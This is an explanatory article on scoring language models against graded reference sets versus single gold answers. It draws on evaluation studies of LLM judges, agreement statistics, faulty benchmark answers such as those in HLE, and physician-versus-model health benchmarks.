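# Judging language models against several graded responses instead of one gold answer

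## What a reference answer does in an evaluation

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Developers, buyers and researchers need to know how good its replies are, but no team can read them all, so much of the evaluation is automated. In one common method, evaluators store a response to each test prompt in advance, and a scoring procedure compares the model's output with it. Usually there is one stored response per prompt, and the procedure treats it as correct. For certain kinds of prompt, one proposal is to store several graded responses instead, usually from different models and of differing quality.

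The vocabulary is easiest to see on an ordinary request: "Write a short note asking my upstairs neighbour to keep the music down after ten." The output under evaluation is the *candidate*. A *reference* is another response to the same prompt, with which the evaluator compares the candidate. Suppose an annotator, someone whose job is to write or label test data, writes a friendly four-line note as the reference. If the evaluator treats that note as correct and complete, it is a *gold answer*, and a candidate can lose marks simply for being a different note. A *graded reference set* for the same prompt might look like this:

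| Response | What the note does | Grade out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Asks kindly, names the hour, leaves a phone number | 9 |
| B | Asks kindly but forgets the hour | 6 |
| C | Names the hour in the tone of a parking notice | 4 |
| D | Threatens to call the landlord | 1 |

The weak notes belong there because they give the evaluator examples of failure at this particular task to go with the example of success. A *judge* is a language model that an evaluator prompts to score or compare candidates.

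### From a reference to a score

The simplest method is exact match, in which a script extracts the final answer from the candidate and checks whether it is the same string as the reference. This takes very little compute, but it can easily mark a correct answer wrong. For example, "2.00" and "2$" can be the same answer to a question about a price, but they are different strings. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared rule-based scoring on 36 models and 15 tasks with the verdicts of a judge that read the question, the candidate and the reference. On a sample of these verdicts, 11 human evaluators agreed with the judge 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tasks, rule-based scoring lowered the measured accuracy of one model, Qwen-3 32B, by nearly 24 points and its ranking by about 18 places. Almost all of that loss came from the string comparison rather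 than from failures to find the answer in the output.

Word overlap is a less strict test. BLEU, a measure for machine translation, calculates the share of the candidate's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word runs, that also occur in one or more human translations. It averages these shares and multiplies the result by a penalty if the candidate is too short. Papineni (2002) points out in *Machine Translation Evaluation* that a candidate with no words in common with the references scores 0, however fluent it is. Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a measure of the same name for summaries. ROUGE also counts shared words and runs of words, but it emphasizes recall, which is how much of the human-written summary appears in the machine's. Its variants count different units, from short runs to longer sequences and pairs of words.

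Overlap scores can also mark correct answers as wrong. On tasks that ask a model to find an answer in a passage, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used a version of ROUGE for the rule-based scoring. Three Gemma-3 models lost between 27 and 31 points of accuracy, although almost all their outputs followed the required format. The usual cause was wordiness, because a right answer inside a long sentence has low overlap with a two-word reference.

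The remaining route gives the reference to a judge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write it as a function,

$$v = \text{LLM}(q, r, c),$$

where $q$ is the question, $r$ the reference, $c$ the candidate and $v$ the verdict. A judge can see that "2.00" and "2$" are the same price, and the reference can make up for what the judge gets wrong by itself. An early demonstration comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. With a reference solution in the prompt the failures fell to 3 of 20. The sample is tiny and the judge is long out of date, but the mechanism is plain enough: checking an answer against a solution is easier than checking it against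 nothing.

A language model judge uses a reference less predictably than a string comparison does. Lee and colleagues replaced the correct references in four question sets with wrong ones, wrote candidate answers to match one version or the other, and instructed thirteen judges to mark strictly by the reference provided. A judge that followed the instruction would have done equally well with correct and wrong references. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 98.5% to 49.8%, and its worst errors were rejections of candidates that matched the reference it was given. GPT-5's accuracy dropped only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the problem may be shrinking. Still, what a judge learned in training can affect its verdict alongside the reference, so including grades in the prompt does not guarantee that the judge will follow them.

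### Forms of judging

A judge can look at one response, two, or many. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, give the standard names:

- In *pointwise* judging, the judge scores one candidate alone: this note to the neighbour gets 7 out of 10.
- In *pairwise* judging, the judge reads two responses and picks the better one, or declares a tie.
- In *listwise* judging, the judge orders a whole list, or places a candidate within a list that is already in order.

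A judge can use a graded reference set in all of these ways. It can read the four notes as examples of what a 9 or a 4 means before scoring the candidate, compare the candidate with each note in turn, or place it between B and C. Converting these verdicts into a number is a separate step.

In *reference-free* judging, the judge sees only the prompt and the candidate. Nobody has to write or collect references in advance, which suits open-ended prompts. Its weakness, according to Li and colleagues, is that the verdict is only as good as the judge's knowledge of the subject.

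These forms can conflict, even though scores imply comparisons and comparisons imply an order. Li and colleagues note that a judge may give one response a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the one it scored 4 when it sees the two side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. The order in which responses are presented also affects verdicts. The usual remedy in pairwise judging is to ask twice with the responses swapped and record a tie if the verdict flips. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, did this with five recent judges and found that between 79% and 89% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap.

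### How researchers test an evaluation method

Researchers have to check an evaluation method against something, usually human judgment. According to Papineni, a translation metric is good to the extent that it predicts what people would decide.

Percentage agreement is the most direct test of a judging method. People and the method each choose between the same pairs of responses, and the researcher reports how often their choices match. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This result did much to make language models accepted as judges.

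The trouble with the figure is that guessing earns part of it. With two equally common verdicts, a coin agrees with people half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side returns each verdict. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) computed agreement and kappa for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a question set built by Zheng and colleagues. They found that a judge with about 85% agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48.

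The 85% agreement figure is flattering on its own, but the gap between it and the kappa of 0.48 probably overstates the role of luck. If chance agreement were 50%, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 71%. Part of the difference likely comes from ties, which are hard cases. Norman and colleagues exclude pairs that people called a tie from percentage agreement but seem to include them in kappa.

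Both of those figures concern single verdicts. Often the evaluator wants an order instead: which response is best, which system is second. For orders the common statistic is Kendall's tau, and the four notes are enough to compute it. People ranked them A, B, C, D. Suppose an automatic method, which has no access to the grades, scores A at 7, B at 8, C at 3 and D at 5, so that its order is B, A, D, C. Four responses make six pairs:

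| Pair | People prefer | The method prefers | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | No |
| A and C | A | A | Yes |
| A and D | A | A | Yes |
| B and C | B | B | Yes |
| B and D | B | B | Yes |
| C and D | C | D | No |

Tau is the number of pairs in the same order, minus the number in the opposite order, over the total number of pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{4 - 2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

Tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders, and 0 on average for unrelated orders. With so few items, a single pair can change tau a lot. If the method had ordered C and D correctly, tau would have doubled to 0.67.

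The same calculation works for whole systems. Han and Kim had five judges re-decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The comparisons covered nine systems, which form 36 pairs. The two judges closest to the human ranking each had a tau of 0.89, which means each put two pairs in the wrong order. Two others had a tau of 0.67, or six wrong pairs, and the last had 0.17, or fifteen.

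A judge can rank models much as humans do and still often disagree with them on individual comparisons. One of the two best rankers in that study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a kappa of only 0.30 on individual comparisons. Its errors largely cancelled out when the researchers added up hundreds of comparisons. Some may not have been errors, since each comparison had only one user's vote, and a user can vote oddly. A claim that a method "agrees with humans" should therefore specify whether it means individual verdicts or rankings. A developer choosing between two models can tolerate noisy verdicts if the ranking is right, but someone checking whether a particular answer is safe to send needs that one verdict to be reliable.

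### The two assumptions behind a gold answer

Scoring against a gold answer assumes that the gold answer is correct and that candidate answers are worse the more they differ from it.

An arithmetic question has a reference answer that anybody can verify. The product of 17 and 24 is 408, and a candidate answer with any other number is wrong. An answer either matches or doesn't, so nobody needs to decide whether 409 is closer than 12. The one practical difficulty is recognising 408 when it is written in different ways.

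These assumptions also hold for fixed facts if the question writers take enough care. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes the rules for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer, which often meant spelling out the question's scope, and the answer could not change over time. The writer had to link to a page that supported the answer, and a second person then answered the question independently. Most of these rules support the assumption that the reference answer is correct. Requiring a single answer also supports the assumption about distance, because when only one answer is right, any answer with a different meaning must be wrong.

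Translation is a middle case. BLEU assumes that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional's, although Papineni also says that translation has no single gold standard. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, tested this assumption on Arabic documents with only one reference translation. Across five translators, BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.98 with human ratings, where 1 would mean that the two rose exactly in step. But two of the five translators were people, and even a crude measure could distinguish them from the translation software of 2002. The same researchers also compared how human translators render the names of people and places, and found complete agreement only about 80% of the time for Romance languages and around 60% for Arabic and Chinese. A competent translator would therefore lose marks on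 names alone when scored against another competent translator's work. Closeness to the reference separated bad translations from good ones well enough, but among good translations it would partly have measured differences in the translators' habits.

The assumption that responses closer to the reference are better fails when the task is to write a note to a neighbour. Even if the annotator's note is correct, a better note could share almost no phrases with it, and a worse one that threatens to call the landlord could reuse most of its wording.

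### The case for graded sets, premise by premise

The argument for replacing gold answers with graded reference sets depends on several separate claims. Researchers have tested several of them individually, but there seems to be no study of the whole proposal, so evidence for one claim is little support for the next. If the third or fourth claim is false, the scores mean little. If only the fifth is false, graded sets would work, but there would be no reason to prefer them to gold answers.

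1. Gold answers fail in three situations: when a prompt has no single correct answer, when it exceeds the annotators' expertise, and when the right answer depends on what a live tool, such as a weather service, returns at that moment.
2. Graded responses supply the information that a gold answer lacks in those situations.
3. The responses and their grades are trustworthy enough to score against, even when language models wrote the responses.
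4. The choice of set does not decide the result: another reasonable set of responses would put the candidates in much the same order.
5. Rival methods do no better on these prompts, whether they judge without references, check the answer live, or use a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a response should meet.

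## Prompts with no single correct answer

The phrase "no single correct answer" covers three situations, and they call for different references.

- *One answer in many wordings.* A translator of a Chinese sentence might write "The apple is my most loved fruit but the banana is her most loved" or "My favorite fruit is apple, while hers beloved is banana". The two share few phrases, but they mean the same thing.
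- *A countable set of correct answers.* The prompt "Name two countries that border Switzerland" leaves five countries to choose from, and so ten correct pairs. France and Italy is no better an answer than Austria and Liechtenstein.
- *A truly open prompt.* Two good notes to the noisy neighbour can differ in substance. One leaves a phone number, and the other offers to agree on quiet hours that suit both households. Which is better depends on what the reader values, and nobody could list every good note.

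A competent judge can recognize different wordings of the same answer with one reference, and a list of accepted answers is enough when the correct answers can be enumerated. Only open-ended prompts need more, so only they support the case for using sets of graded responses.

### One answer in many wordings

Before judges could reliably recognise a paraphrase, researchers tried to compensate for strict word-overlap metrics by storing more wordings of each reference. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Div-Ref, in which GPT-3.5 rewrote a human-written reference ten times, each time following a different instruction, such as to change the sentence structure, use synonyms or write less formally. A metric then compared the candidate with the original and each rewrite, and the candidate kept its highest score. The fruit sentences come from this paper. The second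 has a BLEU score of 0.014 against the first alone, and 0.251 when three rewrites are added.

The table shows how this affected four translation metrics. The middle columns give the share of translation system pairs that each metric ranked in the same order as people did. The last two columns give Kendall's tau on single sentences translated from Chinese to English.

| Metric | System pairs, one reference | System pairs, Div-Ref | Tau, one reference | Tau, Div-Ref |
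|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 71.5% | 77.7% | 0.145 | 0.194 |
| BERTScore | 77.4% | 82.1% | 0.316 | 0.342 |
| BLEURT | 84.7% | 84.7% | 0.361 | 0.377 |
| COMET | 82.8% | 83.9% | 0.356 | 0.368 |

BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, so it gives some credit for synonyms. BLEURT and COMET are models trained to predict human ratings. The gains were largest for BLEU, which cannot recognise synonyms, and small for the trained metrics. This suggests that the rewrites mostly made up for a weakness in the metric. They may also have helped slightly in other ways, since two metrics built on language models improved too, but those models date from 2023. For all but the simplest metrics, the benefit levelled off as the number of rewrites grew, and Tang and colleagues suggest that more than 20 would not be worth generating.

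Div-Ref is designed to add new wordings but no new content. The researchers had GPT-3.5 check whether each rewrite kept the original's meaning, and they counted the 94.6% that did as successes. A rewrite that added a new and correct idea would have counted as a failure. Ten rewrites of "France and Italy" will therefore not include Austria, even if Austria is also a correct answer, and ten rewrites of a note that leaves a phone number will not offer another way to get in touch.

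By 2025 a judge could do the same job with the original reference alone. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) removed the options from multiple-choice questions and had models answer freely. A judge then decided whether each answer matched the correct option, which served as its reference. The researchers tested judges on hard problems from MATH, a set of mathematics questions whose answers a program can check. They measured agreement between judge and program with Scott's pi, which corrects for chance and reads like kappa. With the reference, Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, reached 0.97, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98. DeepSeek-V3 reached only 0.72 without it.

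Chandak and colleagues graded ordinary-language answers by hand. The small judges agreed with a human grader nearly as well as two human graders agreed with each other, and some larger judges did just as well. The human graders also compared each answer with the reference, because they could not have settled graduate-level science questions unaided. The result therefore shows that a judge can recognise a match about as well as a person can, which is all it needs to do when one correct answer has many wordings. It does not show whether the references were right or complete.

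### A countable set of correct answers

Chandak and colleagues got that result on questions they had filtered. Many multiple-choice questions depend on their options ("Which of the following is correct?"), and others have several right answers once the options are removed. Two annotators therefore rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer. The comparison with human graders used only the questions that both annotators said met both criteria.

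| Question set | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), rated by annotators | 198 | 126 | 36% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects), first filter by a language model | 12,000 | about 5,500 | 54% |
| MMLU-Pro, sample of the remainder rated by annotators | 800 | 493 | 38% |

If the sample is typical, about 28% of MMLU-Pro would remain after both filtering steps. This figure is rough because the researchers balanced the sample by subject. The share removed also overstates how often questions have several correct answers, because the filters removed vague questions too. The filters removed many questions in law, psychology and history, but a smaller share in subjects with numerical answers. Chandak and colleagues say their results do not apply to questions with several correct answers, and they recommend giving the judge a list of references for these.

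Without the filter or a full list of correct answers, some correct answers are marked wrong. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how often this happens in EVOUNA, a collection of short answers from five question-answering systems, each marked by comparison with a list of references. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers without seeing the references. From their labels, Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA are factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct are wrong.

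A judge that sees only the references does not solve this problem. In an earlier batch, annotators found 26 correct answers that EVOUNA's labels mark as incorrect. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from judges that saw retrieved facts. Besides missing entries, wrong or incomplete references can cause such errors. In a separate audit of 52 questions, Feng and colleagues found 11 whose reference lists were partly wrong. They also found references that covered only part of the answer, such as one that named where a river ends when the question also asked for its source.

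Across 624 answers, a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts based on the references wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5. A match with a reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. Wrongful rejections cannot cancel out, unlike the errors in Han and Kim's system rankings, and they would most harm a model that often gives correct but less common answers.

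Feng and colleagues give an example of how missing references can distort an evaluation. They compared rules for estimating how likely a model's answer is to be right, using the Brier score. This is the mean squared gap between the estimate and the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Suppose an answer is correct but missing from the references, and one rule gives it a probability of 1.00 while another gives it 0.72. If the answer were labeled correct, the first rule would score 0 and the second about 0.08. Because the answer is missing from the references, it is labeled wrong, and the first rule scores 1 and the second about 0.52. The second rule then looks better, even though its estimate was less accurate.

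This happened on a larger scale in their pilot study of 141 answers, where exact match marked 42% of the correct ones wrong. The rules the researchers had selected beat the model's stated confidence by 0.239 points when scored against exact-match labels, but were 0.103 points worse when scored against human labels. On a fresh set of questions, stated confidence again did better against human labels, but the difference was so small that it could have been chance.

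For a countable set, the obvious remedy is a fuller list. Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, show how to write one. Their benchmark, IslamicTurathBench, has 3,465 questions on classical Islamic scholarship, a field in which recognised scholars can give different valid answers. Its 772 open-ended questions without a source passage use three kinds of reference:

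| Reference | What the judge reads | What a complete response must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | The answer itself | The whole answer |
| Any one of | A list, with a note that any entry is acceptable | At least one entry |
| Any K of | A list, with a note that any K entries are acceptable | At least K entries |

If $A$ is the set of accepted answers and $R$ the set of answers in the response, the response is complete when

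$$|R \cap A| \geq K.$$

For the question about Switzerland, $A$ has five members and $K$ is 2. A response of "France, Italy and Spain" passes this test even though Spain is wrong, so the rule needs a penalty for wrong entries. Gaben and colleagues tell the judge to deduct marks for factual errors in proportion to how serious they are.

Only 32 questions in the benchmark have a list of alternatives. For most of the others, the experts narrowed the question until one answer remained. Even so, after a trial run flagged suspicious questions, they had to change the accepted answers or the required number for 58 of the 772 questions (7.5%). That workload is manageable for short answers in a field the question writers know well.

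In their pilot data, Feng and colleagues found that a judge given only the reference answers had a lower error (0.046) than their own method, which also looks up facts (0.069). They conclude that the extra work of looking up facts may not be worthwhile when the references are complete and current.

A list of accepted answers, like a graded reference set, holds several responses to one prompt. But every entry on the list is equally correct, so grades would add nothing. Collecting responses from several models might help an annotator find missing entries, though the entries the annotator verified would all have the same grade.

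### Open prompts

A list of acceptable answers stops working when answers are longer. One question in LFQA-E, a test set for evaluation methods, is how police track down a criminal during a manhunt. The reference answer includes watching the suspect's relatives and friends, appealing to local television, scanning licence plates and setting traps on social media. One response adds tracking dogs and another adds roadblocks, both of which are sensible methods missing from the reference.

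*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automatic methods choose the better of two such answers when given a reference. The set has 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons. The English questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the top-ranked answer serves as the reference. The Chinese questions come from examinations and practice papers, with references from teachers and professors. Two experts reviewed each reference, and either could reject it. The researchers chose competing answers of similar quality, some written by people and some by two models of comparable strength, and allowed ties.

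People with doctorates agreed with the human labels 79.9% of the time. GPT-5, the newest judge the study names, agreed 62.5% of the time, GPT-4o 57.5% and ROUGE 52.6%. Choosing by length alone matched them 47.7% of the time. GPT-5 is now an old model, so the gap between models and people may have narrowed. Part of the gap came from ties that the judges missed. GPT-4o recognised only 9.2% of the ties in English and 14.6% in Chinese, and the other judges in that comparison did worse. Without ties, GPT-4o's overall accuracy rises to 63.9%. Missing ties matters for open prompts because two different answers can easily be equally good.

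Accuracy also depended on the subject. These are the results of three judges on the Chinese questions:

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 58.3% | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| Geography | 62.0% | 53.5% | 64.0% |
| Law | 46.1% | 56.9% | 54.9% |
| History | 51.8% | 46.9% | 58.4% |
| Politics | 49.1% | 42.5% | 53.2% |
| Psychology | 44.8% | 49.0% | 42.7% |

Results are mixed on whether judges do worse where answers are more a matter of interpretation. None of the 14 methods that Fan and colleagues compared by subject reached 50% in psychology, but on the English questions GPT-4o was weakest in physics (55.9%) and mathematics (58.1%) and did better in economics (63.0%). The study also doesn't report human accuracy by subject, so some of these questions may be hard for everybody.

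Accuracy also depended on who wrote the answers. On the Chinese questions, every method was less accurate when both answers came from models, and DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell the most, by 14.2 points. On the English questions, most methods also got worse when model-written answers were involved. Only reward models, which output a single quality score for a response, stayed about level. This is a problem for developers, who mostly want to compare models with each other.

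These results are weaker evidence against using a single reference than they seem. People given the same references reproduced the labels much better than the judges did, so the references held most of the information needed. Fan and colleagues examined the errors of two judges and found that they usually came from failing to pick out the key points or failing to penalise irrelevant or incorrect material. Both are faults in how the judge reads, and a more capable judge might avoid them with the same reference.

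LFQA-E also cannot measure what a single reference leaves out. Its annotators extracted the key points from the reference and chose the response that covered more of them, so the human labels, too, give no credit for points missing from the reference, such as tracking dogs and roadblocks.

Disagreement among people is more direct evidence that open prompts differ in kind. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), annotators who rated answers to open-ended queries often preferred different ones, yet the average ratings of those answers were close, which implies that several were about equally good. Model judges' ratings matched human ratings less well where the annotators disagreed. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the data points. A judge's two-way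 verdicts were correct 93% of the time where everyone agreed, but only about 76% of the time where the most common label lacked a majority. Some of that drop comes from the labels themselves, because a label that most raters did not choose is a poor standard of correctness.

A longer list of references does not help much with this variety, because the next good note to the neighbour will probably match none of them. The reasoning behind graded sets for open prompts is that the judge could compare quality instead of looking for a match. It could decide whether a note with new content is as good as the one graded 9 or closer to the one graded 6. None of these studies tests whether judges can make that comparison.

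### Whether a clearer prompt would be enough

A sceptic could say that an open prompt is just incomplete. If the request specified the note's length, its tone and how well the neighbours know each other, perhaps the raters would agree and a single gold answer would be enough.

In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), people and models chose between two responses to queries that left out important information. In one condition, the evaluators saw only the query and the responses. In the other, they also saw follow-up questions with answers that clarified the request. The added context raised agreement between evaluators by 3 to 10 percentage points and reversed the ranking of some pairs of models. So some of the disagreement that looked like a difference in taste came from different assumptions about the user.

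Gaben and colleagues included only questions that were clear. Where scholars disagree, the question names a source, an author or a school. One asks whether a woman may act as agent in the divorce of her husband's other wife "according to the stronger view in the Shāfiʿī school". That phrase let the experts write a reference with a definite answer, because without it a response based on another school's view might be just as valid. For questions of this kind, an evaluator should try rewriting the prompt before collecting a set of graded responses.

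The method helps, but an agreement gain of 3 to 10 points still leaves much disagreement. The raters of conversation turns could presumably see the earlier turns, yet they agreed unanimously only a quarter of the time. Suppose the prompt for the note to the neighbour says that the neighbours have met twice and asks for a friendly note of under 50 words. This rules out the threat to call the landlord but leaves many acceptable notes, some better than others. Each further detail rules out more of them, but a prompt would have to include the full text of a note to make it the only acceptable one.

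Rewriting a prompt to remove its ambiguity also changes what the test measures. Users often send vague requests, and a developer may want to know how well a model handles them. With the ambiguity gone, a model gets no credit for sensibly guessing what the user needs or for stating its assumption.

The details an evaluator adds to a prompt also partly determine whose needs count. *Contextualized Evaluations* found signs that models' default responses suit users in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies better than users elsewhere. An evaluator who fills in the missing context for a typical user from one of these societies could therefore rate the models more highly than other users would.

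A graded set involves the same choice, but the choice is harder to see. If the annotator who gave a 9 to the note with the phone number values warmth, they may give a brief, polite note a lower grade. Another annotator who values brevity could reverse the two grades without making a mistake, and experts also disagree in this way. Annotators would have to record what they were rewarding with each grade for readers to see the standards behind a graded set as easily as the assumptions in a clarified prompt.

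## Prompts that exceed the annotators' expertise

Even when a prompt has exactly one correct answer, it can be a poor fit for a gold answer because the annotator may not know the correct one. Evaluators usually hire experts, so that physicists write the physics solutions and physicians write the medical replies. An expert's gold answer can still be wrong, which makes correct candidates lose marks. It can also be right but worse than what current models write, in which case the evaluator holds good candidates to a mediocre standard. Careful checking can fix a wrong answer, but it does little to improve a correct answer that is weaker than the models' answers.

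### Wrong gold answers

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations that specialists across theoretical physics contributed from their own research areas, with solutions. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50.

Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, the errors turned out to be in the experts' own solutions, even though these were specialists solving problems they had chosen themselves. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions in every such case. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so even a few uncorrected errors would have noticeably changed the result. The researchers rechecked these solutions because they differed from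 Astra's answers. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to recheck the solution.

Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, is a much larger set of 2,500 very hard questions from subject experts, and developers often quote scores on it. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, audited its physics questions along with five other physics benchmarks. They gave an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, up to five attempts at each of 202 HLE questions. On 98 of them, the scoring procedure rejected every attempt. Physics PhD students then decided where the fault lay:

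| Source of the rejection | Questions |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or faulty gold answer | 86 |
| Correct answer that the scoring procedure did not recognise | 4 |
| Mistake by the model | 8 |

One of the faulty gold answers is easy to spot without any physics. The question concerns the angles between stars as two observers see them, and it asks for the ratio

$$\frac{1-\cos\theta_{14}}{1-\cos\theta_{34}}.$$

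This ratio cannot be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1, but the gold answer was $-\sqrt{2}$. Its author had the right algebra and made a mistake in the final arithmetic, which should have given $2-\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.59.

Fewer than 86 gold answers were wrong, because that category also includes questions that are ambiguous or leave out a necessary assumption. The verdicts are also less certain than they appear in the table. Two reviewers labelled 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24, which a third reviewer settled. In 13 of those disagreements, one reviewer blamed the question or gold answer and the other blamed the model. All the reviewers had read a preliminary review by an AI system, which may have swayed them.

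After Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of the increase comes from dividing by a smaller total, since the model's score was equivalent to about 96 questions out of 202 before the removal and about 91 out of 116 after it. The reviewers' verdicts on individual questions are therefore better evidence than the size of the increase. The selection also slightly favours GPT-5.6-Sol. Nobody audited the questions it had been marked correct on, so any wrong gold answer it happened to match still counts as a success.

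The audit of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, avoids this bias because physicists reviewed every question. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. Four leading models gained 23 to 32 points after the repairs, with the judge unchanged. Kimi K3 fell from first place to third, but its original lead over GPT-5.6-Sol was half a point, or one attempt in 200. The faulty materials had mostly hidden a difference between these two models, which had looked equal.

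Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all of HLE for *HLE-Verified*, using experts with help from models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not establish whether the other 689 were valid. Some revisions changed only the worked explanation, which does not affect scoring. On the questions whose wording or answer they changed, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first among seven models. On the full set of text questions, every model gained about 8 to 12 points and none overtook another.

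### What a 5% error rate does to strong models

HLE's error rate is extreme. A smaller error rate does little harm while models score 40%, but it matters once they score above 90%. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong gold answers, and the scoring procedure adds no errors. On those 50 questions, model X always gives the true answer, while model Y gives the annotator's wrong answer 15 times and the true answer 35 times.

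| | Matches on 950 sound questions | Matches on 50 faulty questions | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 950 | 0 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Model X | 930 | 0 | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Model Y | 920 | 15 | 93.5% | 95.5% |

The wrong gold answers limit a perfect model to a score of 95%. They also rank Y above X, although X is more accurate. Of X's 70 apparent failures, 50 are correct answers, which would mislead anyone studying them to find X's weaknesses.

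In general, if $e$ is the share of wrong gold answers, $a$ a model's accuracy on the sound questions and $m$ the share of wrong gold answers it matches, its score is

$$S = (1-e)\,a + e\,m,$$

and Y overtakes X when

$$e\,(m_Y - m_X) > (1-e)(a_X - a_Y).$$

The cap therefore follows from the errors alone, but a reversal requires one model to repeat the annotators' mistakes more often than another. The HLE results show roughly how much models differ in this. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues later revised, models had matched 8% to 20% of the original references. Some of those matches were legitimate, since a revision could change the question's wording and keep the answer. If $m$ differs by 12 points and the error rate $e$ is 5%, Y can overtake X only when X leads by less than about 0.6 points on the sound questions. At an error rate of 30%, the limit is about 5 points.

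If wrong gold answers limit a perfect model to a score of 95%, a model that memorised the gold answers during training could score higher, because it would match the wrong ones too. A score of 98% would therefore be a reason to suspect that the answers had leaked.

None of this requires a graded set. Chandra and colleagues corrected the solutions and kept scoring against one answer per problem, which works because each calculation has a definite result. Responses from several models can help find wrong gold answers, as long as the models don't all make the same error. But once an expert has confirmed the right answer, those responses don't need to be graded.

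### Correct answers that are worse than the candidates

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a toddler's fever. A physician writes a short, accurate gold answer that says to offer fluids and call a doctor if the fever lasts. Candidate P paraphrases it. Candidate Q gives the same advice, asks the child's age and lists the symptoms that need emergency care. A score that rewards closeness to the gold answer would rank P above Q.

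Pairwise judging would probably get this case right, scoring P as a tie and Q as a win. But a third candidate that is better than Q would also score only a win. As models improve, they all approach a 100% win rate against the same gold answer, and the differences between them shrink to a few tasks. On a test with 220 tasks, models with win rates of 95% and 97% are about four tasks apart.

The best-known evidence that expert answers can be this weak comes from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, developed with 262 physicians. A judge marks each response against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation, so OpenAI could score physicians' responses the same way as models'. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians who wrote without AI help scored lowest. Those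 who started from the responses of September 2024 models could improve them. By April 2025, editing no longer put the physicians ahead, and the unedited responses of GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored theirs. National Law Review's *HealthBench* (2025) likewise describes improvement only over the older models' responses.

OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. Responses from physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and a version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinical work scored 59.0. Grok 4.2 scored below the physicians, at 36.1. About a third of the conversations came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses,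 so the choice of test cases probably didn't favor the models.

The scoring may have helped the models, though. OpenAI designed both tests and ran its own models on them, and it acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. Under a list of criteria, a response earns credit for each point it covers, so a physician's brief, correct reply can score lower than a long one even if both would serve a patient equally well. Some of the gap could therefore reflect more thorough written answers rather than better medical advice.

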